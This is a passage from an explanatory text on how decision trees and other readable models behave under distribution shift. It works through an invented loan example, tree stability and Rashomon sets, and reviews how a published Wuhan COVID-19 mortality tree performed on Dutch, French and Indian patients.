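In the loan example, the share of applicants classed as defaulters rises from 10 to 40 per cent. The share with debt ratios above 0.4 rose from 40 to 70 per cent, and the share of these who earn less than 30,000 rose from 25 to about 57 per cent. If debt had changed first, it would have added 7.5 percentage points and income the other 22.5. If income had changed first, it would have added 12.9 points and debt 17.1. ShapShift averages each contribution over the possible orders, a method known as the Shapley value, which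 attributes 12.3 points to debt and 17.7 to income.

For a single tree, this accounts for the whole change. In an ensemble, the average prediction within one tree's leaf can also change, because the other trees divide the leaf's cases further. ShapShift therefore adds a term for the part of the change left unexplained and chooses the tree that makes this part smallest. In a random forest of 100 trees for breast cancer, the predicted rate of malignancy was 25.3 percentage points lower for cases reported after January 1989 than for cases from that month. The best tree left 0.4 per cent of this drop unexplained and the worst left 31.2 per cent.

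For a neural network, Bewley and colleagues fit a surrogate tree, which imitates the network and is easier to read. They choose its splits to keep the unexplained part small. In data on diabetes, this left 8.1 per cent of the change unexplained, compared with 73 per cent for an ordinary surrogate of the same size. Across 250 differences between US states and years in census data, the unexplained part averaged less than 6 per cent for forests, boosted trees and neural networks. A single tree has a guarantee, but the method usually comes close for other models too.

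Bewley and colleagues trained every model in the census test on data from both sides of the shift, so the results apply to explaining a change after it has happened. ShapShift also explains changes in predictions, not errors. When leaf C's error rises from 30 to 50 per cent, no prediction changes and the method has nothing to attribute. Even a complete account of the predictions does not identify the cause. The main factor in the breast cancer example was an increase in cases with at most two normal nucleoli, which they note could reflect either a biological difference or a change in testing.

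### Changed people and changed records

A change in the population and a fault in the records can produce the same leaf counts. Suppose the applicants are unchanged, but a failed link between two databases sets the income of everyone who belongs in leaf B to zero. They all land in leaf C, whose share rises from 10 to 40 per cent, just as it did in the new town. The error forecast from the leaf counts is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 15 per cent. But 90 per cent of the misplaced applicants repay, so the tree's errors on them amount to 27 per cent of all applicants. Adding 3 per cent from leaf A and 3 per cent from those who belong in leaf C gives a total error of 33 per cent.

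Someone reading the tree might suspect a fault because nobody reaches leaf B any more, but a chart of recorded incomes would reveal it just as well.

Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, study how to estimate a model's current performance before outcomes arrive. They begin with a model that predicts which users will leave a music streaming service, and compare two existing methods. Importance weighting assumes that the mix of users changed while the link between recorded inputs and outcomes stayed the same. Optimal transport pairs each new case with old labelled cases and borrows their outcomes, assuming that only the recorded inputs changed. Leest and colleagues made users less active, simulated a failed link that recorded the activity of half the users as zero, and then did both. They measured performance by the F1 score,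 which runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many departing users the model finds with how many of its warnings are correct. The average errors in the estimated score were:

| What changed | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Activity was wrongly recorded as zero | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

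Each method did well when its assumption held, but otherwise did worse than assuming that performance had stayed the same. Leest and colleagues therefore use records from the data pipeline, such as a flag for a failed link, to find out what went wrong. They reproduce the fault on old cases with known outcomes, adjust those cases for changes in the population, and measure the model's performance on them. In tests on real datasets with simulated faults, separating the effects of faults from those of population changes generally improved the estimates. It also helped estimate how much performance a repair would recover, so engineers can decide which fault to fix first.

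This testing works for any model, and the information it needs comes from outside the model. The testing cannot detect a shift that affects only the outcomes, because it uses no recent outcomes.

### How common conditional shifts are

Monitoring only the inputs cannot detect a conditional shift that leaves them unchanged. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) demonstrates this with a detector for neural networks pretrained to make predictions from tables. When the researchers swapped the outcome labels in the test data but kept the inputs the same, accuracy fell sharply, but the detector responded no more than it did without any shift. When they changed how common each outcome was, accuracy barely changed, yet the detector responded wherever this altered the mix of inputs. A lender that monitors only how many cases reach each leaf could likewise miss a harmful shift or spend time investigating a harmless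 one.

How much this matters depends on how often the link between input and outcome changes in practice. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, examined natural shifts in five tabular datasets with 86,000 model configurations and found that changes in this link, called conditional shifts, were the most common kind. As Bewley and colleagues note, they also used a decision tree to look for the regions of input space where the link had changed most, so here too a tree can help to diagnose other models. Finding these regions requires outcomes from the new setting.

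The same recorded features can lead to different outcomes in different places, probably because tables leave out relevant factors. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) contrasts tables with images, which people label consistently across settings. Two applicants with the same recorded debt and income can differ in job security or family support, and these may differ between towns. In medicine, *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) explains that patients with the same recorded features can have different prospects at different centres, because standards of care differ or the records omit factors such as genetic alterations. This is one reason even a very short tree, such as one built from COVID-19 patients at one hospital, needs testing at other hospitals.

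*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) reports a less clear result. It assembled 15 prediction tasks in which well-tuned tree ensembles lost accuracy under a shift. The losses ranged from about 1 percentage point, for predicting incomes in a different region, to 34 points, for predicting pupils' answers at different schools. The task closest to the lender's was predicting repayment of home equity loans for borrowers at a different level of estimated risk, and accuracy on it fell by almost 23 points.

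The size of the loss had a correlation of about 0.7 with the change in how common each outcome was. It had no clear relation to measures of covariate or conditional shift. An exploratory analysis suggested that covariate shift might account for most of the remaining loss, which seems to conflict with Liu and colleagues' findings, but the two studies used different datasets and measured different things. Gardner and colleagues also selected tasks in which a loss occurred, so their tasks are not a representative sample of shifts.

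The correlation also cannot show which part of the loan formula matters more. The old figures imply that 5 per cent of people in leaf A, 10 per cent in leaf B and 70 per cent in leaf C default, or 13 per cent overall. The new shares alone raise the overall rate to 32.5 per cent. If half of the people in leaf C then repay, the overall rate falls to 24.5 per cent, although the tree makes more mistakes. The overall rate can therefore change because the share of people in each leaf changes, because the default rates within leaves change, or both.

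More recent evidence is also mixed. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) classifies the shifts in eight tasks on business data, such as predicting payment terms. Four were mainly covariate shifts, and four combined covariate and conditional shift. The classification is rough because it relies on summary measures, such as how much each feature moved and how much accuracy changed. One task in the combined group gained 63 points in accuracy, and the study notes that accuracy can rise under a shift when the new data contain more of the majority outcome.

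These studies give a lender good reason not to assume that the link will hold in a new town, but they do not give a reliable probability that it will. Once some outcomes from the new town are available, the lender can test for a change by training two classifiers to tell old cases from new ones, one using only the inputs and the other using the inputs and the outcomes. If the second classifier does better, the link has changed. *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (2026) develops a measure from two such classifiers. The measure scored near zero on pure covariate shifts, where the inputs change but the link does not, and it detected the change when 10 per cent of a set of image labels were corrupted. The differences between real groups of human labellers were too small for it to detect.

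### Building trees to withstand a shift

One can also try to build a tree whose error rises less when conditions shift. If every leaf has the same error rate e, the first sum becomes e times the sum of (qᵢ − pᵢ), which is zero because both sets of shares add up to 1. Any movement of people between leaves would then leave the total error unchanged. If leaf error rates differ but stay fixed, the total error cannexceed that of the worst leaf. For the loan tree, this limit is 30 per cent, reached if every applicant lands in leaf C.

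Nemecek, Pevny and Marecek (2023), in *Improving the Validity of Decision Trees as Explanations*, train shallow trees to minimize the highest error rate in any leaf. They argue that a path to an inaccurate leaf is a less valid explanation and may be unfair to the people who receive it. This design also limits the damage when covariate shift changes the share of cases in each leaf, but it does not protect against a change in the link between features and outcome within a leaf. To recover overall accuracy, they add further models inside the leaves, which can bring accuracy close to that of leading tree ensembles. A reader can then no longer get the final prediction from the shallow tree alone.

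Other trees are trained to withstand changes in the recorded inputs. *Learning Optimal Classification Trees Robust to Distribution Shifts* (Justin, Aghaei and colleagues, 2023) is motivated by surveys in which people answer differently because a question is reworded or the interviewer changes. Its method looks for the tree that classifies the most cases correctly after the worst possible set of changes to the inputs, within a fixed limit on total change. Changes count more towards the limit when they affect features that the user considers reliable. If the user thinks that every recorded value has an 80 per cent chance of being right, changing a value by one unit counts as ln 5, or about 1.61. At one of the middle settings in the experiments, the limit is about 0.16 per case, enough to change one value by one unit in about one case in ten.

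To find the worst changes for a given tree, the program calculates the smallest change that would move each correctly classified case into a leaf with a wrong prediction. It applies these changes, starting with the smallest, until it reaches the limit on total change. It then uses the result to rule out trees that do badly under such changes.

Justin and colleagues compared these robust trees with ordinary optimal trees on 12 public datasets, using 5,000 artificially altered test sets for each setting. The robust trees improved worst-case accuracy by up to 12.48 per cent and average accuracy by up to 4.85 per cent. The gains were similar when the changes differed somewhat from those the user had planned for. But when the data did not change, the robust trees at the best-performing settings were on average 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate. The robust trees also had fewer splits, with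 the median falling from four at the mildest settings to zero at the most conservative one. The typical tree at that setting gave everyone the same prediction, so changes in the inputs could not affect it.

Gardner and colleagues found a similar loss of accuracy in methods designed to make other models robust. These methods narrowed the gap between accuracy on old and new data mainly by lowering accuracy on the old data, and none consistently beat standard tree ensembles on the new data. Justin and colleagues changed each case's inputs but kept its outcome fixed. Their tests therefore cover loan applicants who start to report their debts differently, but not applicants who become less likely to repay.

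### Explanations of a model that has been replaced

Organisations often retrain a model after a shift, which can make an earlier reading of it out of date. Ozechi (2026) examined this in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, using isolation forests on card fraud data. An isolation forest is a set of trees with random splits, which flags a case as unusual if a few splits separate it from the rest. Ozechi trained one forest on the earliest 60 per cent of the transactions and tested it on four later periods. In each period, between 54 and 70 per cent of the 376 features had shifted significantly, but two tests found no sign of a conditional shift.

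The isolation forest's F1 score still fell from 0.27 in the first period to 0.20 in the last. An isolation forest learns which cases are unusual, not which are fraudulent, so a change in what is common can worsen its performance even when fraud looks the same as before. A random forest trained on the fraud labels showed no significant loss over the same periods. Changes in the fraud rate may also explain part of the fall, since the F1 score depends on how common fraud is.

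Ozechi then trained a new forest on each later period and checked whether the old forest's explanations still applied. Each explanation ranked the features that contributed most to a case's score. Ozechi tested it by replacing the top five features with typical values and measuring how much the score changed. The old explanations still identified features that affected the new forests' scores, but they were consistently less accurate than explanations from the new forests. The gap did not widen over time, which suggests that it came from replacing the model rather than from the increasing time between periods.

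A single readable tree makes it easier to see what retraining changed, since anyone can compare the old splits with the new ones. But the lender calculated its leaf counts and error rates for the old regions. If retraining moves the debt threshold from 0.4 to 0.35, the lender has to count the errors again before it can make another forecast.

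## How have readable models fared on new populations?

The lender's figures are invented, but doctors ran a similar test on a real tree during the COVID-19 pandemic. In *An interpretable mortality prediction model for COVID-19 patients*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used blood samples from 485 patients in the Wuhan region of China to build a tree that predicts whether a patient will die. They reported that its predictions were more than 90 per cent accurate more than 10 days in advance, and proposed it as a simple rule for deciding whom to treat first. Groups in several countries then tested the tree on their own patients, and the results ranged from fairly good to little better than chance.

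### The Wuhan tree

The tree uses three blood measurements. Lactate dehydrogenase (LDH) is an enzyme that leaks out of damaged tissue, C-reactive protein (CRP) rises with inflammation, and lymphocytes are a type of white blood cell, measured here as a percentage of all white blood cells. Trisotech's *Decision Modeler Report*, a software company's version of the tree based on an early draft of the paper, gives these thresholds and death rates:

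| LDH (units per litre) | CRP (mg per litre) | Lymphocytes | Death rate | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 365 or more | any | any | 98% | dies |
| below 365 | below 41.2 | any | 0% | survives |
| below 365 | 41.2 or more | above 14.7% | 25% | survives |
| below 365 | 41.2 or more | 14.7% or less | 85% | dies |

This tree is among the easiest published models to read, and a doctor could memorise it and apply it in seconds. The first split also makes medical sense because, as Yan and colleagues note, high LDH accompanies tissue breakdown in several diseases, including pneumonia.

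### A test with 13 deaths

Yan and colleagues had complete measurements for 351 of the patients they used for training, and they tested the tree on another 110. Of those 351 patients, 159 (45 per cent) died, compared with 13 (12 per cent) of the test patients. With so few deaths, the test provided little evidence of how well the tree identifies patients who will die. Even if a tree identified all 13, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true detection rate would extend down to about 75 per cent.

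Researchers who re-analysed the data trained the same kind of tree 1,000 times, each time on a different random 70 per cent of the training patients, and tested every tree on the same 110 people. Precision, the share of death predictions that were correct, averaged 0.70 and ranged from 0.52 to 0.81. Recall, the share of actual deaths that the tree predicted, averaged 0.86 and ranged from 0.62 to 1, so the tree with the lowest recall missed five of the 13 deaths. Results for survivors varied much less. A reader could not tell from the published tree's splits whether it performed better than most trees trained this way.

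### Dutch and French patients

Chatterjee, Wilmink and colleagues (2022), in *Improving and Externally Validating Mortality Prediction Models for COVID-19*, applied the tree to the original Wuhan data and to patients from the Netherlands and France. The French patients were in intensive care. These counts follow from the group sizes and the published percentages:

| Patients | Died | Deaths predicted | Survivors predicted to die | Balanced accuracy |
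|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wuhan (original data) | 154 of 344 | 144 of 154 (94%) | 38 of 190 (20%) | 0.868 |
| Dutch | 61 of 305 | 53 of 61 (87%) | 147 of 244 (60%) | 0.633 |
| French | 42 of 116 | 39 of 42 (93%) | 61 of 74 (82%) | 0.552 |

The published table gives slightly different balanced accuracies for the tree (0.865, 0.594 and 0.601). These figures appear to average the wrong quantities, the share of survival predictions and the share of death predictions that were correct. The counts above reproduce both shares in all three datasets. They also reproduce the published area under the curve, which equals balanced accuracy for a yes-or-no rule.

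The tree still identified most of the patients who died, but it also predicted death for most of the survivors, which makes it useless for deciding whom to treat first. In the French data, it predicted death for 100 of the 116 patients. Random guessing would give a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

A model based only on the patient's age, which the Wuhan tree does not use, did better than the tree on the Dutch and French patients, with balanced accuracies of 0.750 and 0.648. The French difference could be due to chance, because there were few patients, but the Dutch difference is clear. On the Wuhan patients the tree did better, with 0.868 against 0.759 for age.

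### Could anyone have foreseen the failure?

The blood values of survivors explain most of what happened. The table gives the lower quartile, median and upper quartile of each measurement:

| Survivors | LDH (threshold 365) | CRP (threshold 41.2) | Lymphocytes (threshold 14.7%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wuhan | 201, 251, 312 | 4, 19, 50 | 17, 24, 34 |
| Dutch | 247, 314, 433 | 31, 66, 116 | 9, 15, 22 |
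| French | 324, 389, 515 | 78, 136, 189 | 7, 9, 14 |

In Wuhan, more than three quarters of survivors had LDH below the tree's first threshold of 365. The upper quartile for Dutch survivors was 433, so the first split alone predicted death for more than a quarter of them. The median for French survivors was 389, so the first split predicted death for more than half of them. The other two splits use thresholds of 41.2 for CRP and 14.7 per cent for lymphocytes. More than three quarters of French survivors had CRP above its threshold, and more than three quarters had lymphocytes below theirs, so the tree predicted survival for few of those with LDH below 365.

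A hospital could have worked this out quickly, but it would have needed its own blood results as well as the tree. The tree shows the LDH threshold of 365 but not how common higher values are among patients who recover. The tree's readability could still have helped, because a doctor who already knew that intensive-care patients often have LDH above 365 might have objected on reading the first split, before seeing any local data.

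The survivors' quartiles are available only once patients have recovered. Before then, a hospital could have forecast the tree's error with the method described for the loan tree, which combines the new counts with the old error rates. In the original Wuhan data, the tree was wrong about 21 per cent of the patients it predicted would die and 6 per cent of those it predicted would survive. Applied to the Dutch and French counts, these rates give forecast errors of 16 and 19 per cent, but the actual errors were 51 and 55 per cent. The forecast failed because predictions of death were correct for 79 per cent of the Wuhan patients who received them, but for only 27 per cent of the Dutch and 39 per cent of the French.

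Comparing the number of predicted deaths with the number expected is a cruder check, but it works better here. The tree predicted death for 200 of the 305 Dutch patients. If a hospital knows from earlier patients that about a fifth die, it should expect about 61 deaths, so at least 139 of the 200 predictions must be wrong. That is 46 per cent of all patients, close to the actual error rate. The same calculation for the French data gives an error rate of at least 50 per cent. The check requires a rough local death rate, which a hospital may lack in the first weeks of a new disease, but it doesn't require the outcomes of the patients being assessed. It also works for a black box, because it needs nothing from the model except its predictions.

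Moving the tree's thresholds would have had limited benefit in the Dutch and French data. In Wuhan, the lower quartile of LDH among patients who died was 420, well above the upper quartile among survivors, so a single threshold separated most of the two groups. Among the Dutch patients, the lower quartile for those who died was 351, while a quarter of survivors had values above 433. Any threshold between 351 and 433 would misclassify at least a quarter of each group. In the French data, CRP and lymphocytes hardly differed between patients who died and those who survived, so two of the tree's three measurements were of little use for telling them apart at any threshold.

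The mix of patients in each dataset probably explains part of this. Intensive care patients are all seriously ill, so the blood values of those who survive and those who die overlap more than they would in a group that ranges from mild cases to dying patients.

### When the blood was taken

The printed tree does not specify when to take the blood sample. Karthikeyan, Garg and colleagues (2021) report in *Machine Learning Based Clinical Decision Support System for Early COVID-19 Mortality Prediction* that Yan and colleagues trained and tested the tree only on each patient's final sample. Gemmar (2020), who used the same data, gives the same account in *An interpretable mortality prediction model for COVID-19 patients – alternative approach*.

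A final sample comes shortly before the patient leaves hospital or dies. By then, most survivors have recovered and most of the others are close to death, so the two groups are easy to tell apart. A doctor deciding whom to prioritise has only the first sample, taken when many future survivors are still very ill.

Yan and colleagues got the figure of 10 days by testing the tree on earlier samples. But Karthikeyan and colleagues argue that this test gave too much weight to the many samples taken shortly before the outcome. They report that the tree's F1 score fell from 0.97 one day before the outcome to 0.68 at 17 days before. Gemmar adds that the hospital had not taken samples at regular intervals. When he tried to add each patient's trend over time to his own model, he could calculate a trend for only 195 of the training patients.

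The best evidence on timing comes from Chang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Validation and refinement of two interpretable models for coronavirus disease 2019*. They applied the unchanged tree to 944 patients from three hospitals in Wuhan, of whom 79 died, first with each patient's last measurements and then with the first ones after admission:

| Measurements | Accuracy | Deaths missed | Survivors predicted to die | Precision for deaths |
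|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 94.7% | 6 of 79 | 44 of 865 | 0.62 |
| First | 83.6% | 10 of 79 | 145 of 865 | 0.32 |

The patients and the tree were the same in both rows, so the timing of the blood test accounts for the whole difference. Using the first measurements roughly tripled the number of errors, and nearly all the additional errors were predictions that survivors would die. Accuracy also fell below the 91.6 per cent a hospital would get by predicting that everyone would survive. Even these results may somewhat overstate the tree's accuracy, because Chang and colleagues filled in some missing blood values with averages for patients who had the same outcome.

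The low precision also has a simpler cause. Suppose the tree correctly predicts 93.5 per cent of deaths and wrongly predicts death for 20 per cent of survivors, as it did in Chatterjee and colleagues' version of the original data. Among 1,000 patients of whom 84 die, it would correctly predict about 79 deaths and wrongly predict about 183. Only 30 per cent of its death predictions would be correct, almost the same as Chang and colleagues found with first measurements. In the original data, where 45 per cent of patients died, 79 per cent of its death predictions were correct. Precision could therefore fall this far simply because a smaller share of patients died, even if the tree distinguished survivors from those who died equally well. Chang and colleagues also suspect that the high death rate in the original data is a cause.

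But timing and death rates do not explain the Dutch and French results. Using first measurements from Wuhan, the tree predicted death for 17 per cent of survivors there, compared with 60 per cent of Dutch survivors and 82 per cent of French ones. Something about the patients or their care must also have differed.

Other studies confirm that the timing of the sample matters. *Reliable and Interpretable Mortality Prediction With Strong Foresight in COVID-19 Patients* describes separate trees for samples taken at different times, again from Wuhan. The tree for final samples was simpler than the one for admission samples, as one would expect if the values of survivors and of patients who died had diverged by then. In a large Japanese registry, *Serum Lactate Dehydrogenase Level One Week after Admission Is the Strongest Predictor* found that LDH a week into the hospital stay was the best laboratory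 predictor of death, followed by lymphocyte percentage on day eight. A tree that splits on LDH is therefore incomplete without the day the sample should be taken.

Treatment makes early prediction even harder. Chang and colleagues looked at the patients whom a retrained version of the tree had misclassified. Most had arrived in serious condition, with abnormal blood values, and many of them improved with treatment and went home.

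### Indian patients

The tree did better in India than in the Netherlands or France. Bhatia, Makhija and colleagues tested it on 120 patients from hospitals in New Delhi in *Severity and mortality prediction models to triage Indian COVID-19 patients* (2022). They reported an accuracy of 88 per cent for mortality and 65.26 per cent for severity. The "severity" label is puzzling because the tree doesn't predict severity. The group's earlier letter, *Challenges in the application of a mortality prediction model for COVID-19 patients* (2021), uses "survival prediction" where the later paper uses "severity".

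For 120 patients, the two percentages match 22 of 25 and 62 of 95. If 25 patients died and 95 survived, the tree identified 22 of the deaths but predicted death for 33 survivors. That would be about the same share of deaths as it found in the Netherlands, with a lower false alarm rate among survivors (35 per cent compared with 60 per cent). The figures could instead mean that the tree predicted 25 deaths, was right about 22 of them, and missed 33 others. The first reading is more likely, because 25 deaths in 120 is close to the 181 in 815 among all the patients whose data the group collected. Overall accuracy is 70 per cent either way.

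Bhatia and colleagues conclude that such models may be specific to a population, and suggest genetics, population density and access to medical care as possible reasons. Their test can't separate these reasons from one another or from the timing of the samples.

### Whether the tree format was to blame

Other kinds of COVID-19 model also performed worse on new patients. In *Prognostic value of serum/plasma neurofilament light chain for COVID‐19‐associated mortality*, Masvekar, Kosa and colleagues (2022) used a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, to predict death in Italian patients from age, sex and the same three blood markers. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. The AUC was 0.91 in the small group used to build the model.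 In a second group, it was 0.88 for early samples and 0.80 for later ones. In a third group, of critically ill and mostly elderly patients, it was 0.60, with a confidence interval that included 0.5, the value for guessing. Only 62 patients in that group had all three blood values.

Masvekar and colleagues also followed 20 critically ill patients. The three markers fluctuated widely from day to day and were often abnormal in patients who survived. No model, readable or not, can predict much from measurements like these.

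When other researchers tested nine published prognostic models on a single group of intensive-care patients, the AUCs ranged from 0.53 to 0.70. So the Wuhan tree was not unusually bad, and its failure is weak evidence about trees in particular. The tree's simplicity made it easy to test, because any hospital with three routine blood results could apply it without the original software.

### A rule that held up

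Some rules derived from trees have worked well on new populations. The best-known helps doctors decide whether a child with a head injury needs a CT scan, which exposes the child to radiation. Kuppermann, Holmes and colleagues derived it for PECARN, a North American research network, in *Identification of children at very low risk of clinically-important brain injuries after head trauma* (2009). They studied 42,412 children at 25 emergency departments, of whom 376 had a serious brain injury, meaning one that led to death, brain surgery, prolonged intubation or at least two nights in hospital.

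They used recursive partitioning, the method behind the loan tree, to produce one rule for children under two and another for older children. An older child counts as very low risk if all of the following hold:

- normal mental status;
- no loss of consciousness;
- no vomiting;
- no severe mechanism of injury, such as a long fall;
- no signs of a fracture at the base of the skull;
- no severe headache.

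Kuppermann and colleagues tested the rules on children whose data they had not used to derive them. The rule for children under two classified none of the 25 with serious injuries as very low risk. The rule for older children misclassified two of the 63 with serious injuries as very low risk, and neither needed brain surgery.

The PECARN rules then held up at ten hospitals in Australia and New Zealand. *Accuracy of PECARN, CATCH, and CHALICE head injury decision rules in children* (Babl, Borland and colleagues, 2017) reports that they identified all 38 serious injuries among younger children and 97 of 98 among older ones. These figures cover only children who met the conditions for which the rules were designed, about three quarters of the 20,137 in the study.

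The PECARN rules succeeded at an easier task than the one Yan and colleagues set. They only need to identify children who are safe, and they can succeed despite many false alarms. In the original test, 46 per cent of younger children without a serious injury and 40 per cent of older ones didn't qualify as very low risk. The Wuhan tree also still predicted most deaths in new countries, so it would have looked better by the same standard, but it would still have fallen short. Of the 105 Dutch patients it predicted would survive, eight died, whereas only two of the 3,800 older children in PECARN's low-risk group had a serious injury. Under 1 per cent of these children have serious injuries, so the detection rates are better evidence for the rules than the small number of errors in the low-risk group.

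The two studies also differ in ways that plausibly affect how well a model transfers. PECARN had far more patients, from many hospitals, and the researchers recorded the signs when doctors would use them, soon after the injury and before the decision about a scan. The Wuhan tree was built from a few hundred patients, using blood taken at the end of their stay. A doctor could not see these differences by comparing the two printed rules, which are both short and make medical sense.

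### Recidivism models in two states

Courts in the United States use models to estimate the risk that a defendant will commit another crime. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism Prediction* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2020) compared interpretable models with black-box models on records from Broward County in Florida and from Kentucky. The comparison covered six types of crime over two time spans.

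When trained and tested on data from the same region, several of the interpretable models predicted about as well as the black boxes, and better than two tools already in use, COMPAS and the Arnold Public Safety Assessment. Some of the interpretable models fit in a simple table.

Readable models still needed local data. Wang and colleagues tested how models carried over between two regions, and they recommend training them separately for each location and updating them over time. Even in a short scoring table, a point for a previous arrest can mean different things in two places if the police make arrests for different reasons. In some fields, simple models may carry over better because they pick up only the broad patterns that hold everywhere, while complex ones also pick up local quirks.

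## Would slightly different data have given different splits?

When researchers retrained the COVID-19 tree 1,000 times on random samples of the same patients, the resulting trees differed in how many deaths they caught. Greedy tree learners often produce different trees when the data changes slightly, as the loan records also show.

### How one loan can change a tree

Suppose the lender's 100 records also show how long each applicant has held their current job. A debt ratio above 0.4 counts as high debt and an income below 30,000 as low income:

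| | Job under two years | Job two years or more |
|---|---|---|
| Low debt, low income | 5 loans, 2 defaults | 20 loans, 1 default |
| Low debt, higher income | 8 loans, 1 default | 27 loans, 2 defaults |
| High debt, low income | 20 loans, 19 defaults | 5 loans, 2 defaults |
| High debt, higher income | 7 loans, 1 default | 8 loans, 2 defaults |
| All | 40 loans, 23 defaults | 60 loans, 7 defaults |

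Splitting on debt lowers impurity by 0.12, as before, and splitting on job length lowers it by 0.101. A learner limited to three leaves therefore splits on debt first and income second, which produces the earlier loan tree.

Replacing one record in this data changes the top split. If a defaulter with low income, high debt and a long-held job is replaced by a defaulter with low income, low debt and a new job, the reduction from debt falls to 0.107 and the reduction from job length rises to 0.113, so job length goes at the top. The best next split among the 41 people with new jobs is income. The new tree doesn't use debt, and it predicts "defaults" for people with new jobs and low incomes and "repays" for everyone else.

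On the original 100 loans, each tree makes 13 mistakes, and the two disagree about ten people. Someone reading the first tree might explain that heavy debts leave a household too little money to get through a bad month, while someone reading the second might explain that firms lay off their newest staff first. Both explanations are plausible, and neither printed tree shows that a single loan determined which tree was produced.

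A greedy learner makes this worse, because every later split depends on the top one. Bertsimas and Digalakis note in *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models* (2023) that optimal trees, found by searching directly for the best tree, are more stable than greedy ones but still unstable. In the loan example, such a search would find a tie on the original records, and changing one loan would break the tie.

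Bertsimas and Digalakis report that in 1996 Leo Breiman called a procedure unstable if a small change in the data can cause a large change in the model it selects. This commonly happens when many different models have similar accuracy, because a slight change in the data can then change which one is selected. In 2001 Breiman named the existence of many such models the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give contradictory accounts of a murder.

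Breiman used the Rashomon effect to argue against statisticians who treat a fitted model as a description of how the data arose. As Rudin (2025) summarises the argument in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, if many models fit equally well, nobody can determine from the fit which one generated the data. D'Amour (2021) adds in *Revisiting Rashomon* that such models can process the same information in substantially different ways, which makes it hard to draw conclusions from any one of them.

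### Measuring stability and paying for it

To say how unstable a learner is, one needs a measure of how different two trees are. Bertsimas and Digalakis compare their paths. Each path sets a lower and an upper limit on every numerical feature, and the distance between paths p and q is

Σ (|upper limit of p − upper limit of q| + |lower limit of p − lower limit of q|) / (2 × range of the feature),

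plus a penalty λ if the two paths lead to different predictions. A program then pairs the paths of one tree with those of the other so that the total distance is as small as possible. If one tree has more paths, each path without a partner adds an amount that depends on how much of its features' ranges it covers. Dividing by an upper limit on the total, 2^D(2D + λ) for trees of depth D, turns the result into a percentage.

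Suppose debt ratios run from 0 to 1, incomes from 0 to 100,000 and job lengths from 0 to 20 years, with λ = 4. If the loan tree's debt threshold moves from 0.4 to 0.35, the distance between the original and changed trees is 0.2 per cent. The distance between the original loan tree and the tree based on job length is 5.2 per cent.

Bertsimas and Digalakis use this measure to choose trees that are likely to change little when retrained. They train many trees on random samples of an initial batch of data, then many more on samples of the full data. For each tree in the second group, they calculate its average distance from the first group and its accuracy on held-out cases. They discard a tree if another is at least as good on both and better on at least one. The user picks from the remaining trees, about five on average.

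One of their six medical datasets covered 930 patients with sarcoma, a type of cancer. A tree they trained in the ordinary way on half of the training data had a depth of four and used five features. When they trained it again on all of the data, it had a depth of two and used two features. The distance between the two versions was 11.2 per cent. With their method, both versions used the same features and one threshold moved slightly, so the distance was 0.18 per cent.

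Across the six datasets, the most stable trees were on average 38 per cent closer to the earlier trees than the most accurate ones were. Their AUC was 0.76, compared with 0.80 for the most accurate trees. But in three of the six datasets, the most stable tree had a higher average AUC than a tree chosen by ordinary cross-validation, so the loss in AUC, if any, depends on which tree one would otherwise have used.

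The most stable trees were also smaller, averaging about 44 nodes compared with 56. This is probably partly because a tree with few splits has few that can change. A tree with a single leaf could be perfectly stable but useless. Stability also can't correct a fault in all the records. Every tree trained on the Wuhan patients' final blood samples would be affected by the problem with the samples' timing, however similar the trees were.

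### Listing every near-best tree

Retraining reveals some of the alternatives to a tree. For small trees, a program can find all of them, which together are called the Rashomon set. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (Xin, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) introduced TreeFARMS, the first program to list the complete set. It scores each tree by its error rate plus a penalty λ for every leaf, so lower scores are better. The set contains every tree whose score is at most 1 + ε times the best score, where ε is a tolerance the user chooses.

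With λ = 0.01, the loan tree scores 0.13 + 3 × 0.01 = 0.16. No tree built from the three questions about debt, income and job length scores lower on the original records, but ten trees achieve this score. They contain only three different rules for predicting default:

- high debt and low income (two trees);
- a new job and low income (two trees);
- high debt, a new job and low income (six trees, with one mistake fewer and one leaf more).

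Trees with the same rule differ only in the order of their questions.

Real problems have far too many possible trees to check one by one. With 20 yes-or-no features and a depth of four, there are about 8.4 billion billion. TreeFARMS therefore works with unfinished trees. It counts the mistakes in the finished leaves, adds the leaf penalties, and assumes that the unfinished parts will make only unavoidable mistakes, which occur when cases with identical features had different outcomes. If even this optimistic score is over the limit, no completion of the tree can belong to the set, and the program discards them all at once. For example, a tree with a finished leaf that predicts "repays" for everyone with high debt makes at least 24 mistakes. This puts it over the limit of 0.176 for a tolerance of 10 per cent, so the program discards it without checking the ways it could handle low debt.

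The sets can be enormous. For the COMPAS records on rearrest, Xin and colleagues used TreeFARMS to find about a trillion trees within 15 per cent of the best score. The count depends heavily on the settings, since TreeFARMS also produced the far smaller set of rearrest trees that McTavish and colleagues examined. On Monk2, a standard test problem, TreeFARMS found about 100 million trees in 46 seconds. In the same time, a method that samples trees at random according to their probability found 488 distinct ones. Training on many subsets of the data, as a cautious analyst might, yielded about 20,000. Most of the trees from these other two methods were not good enough to belong to the set.

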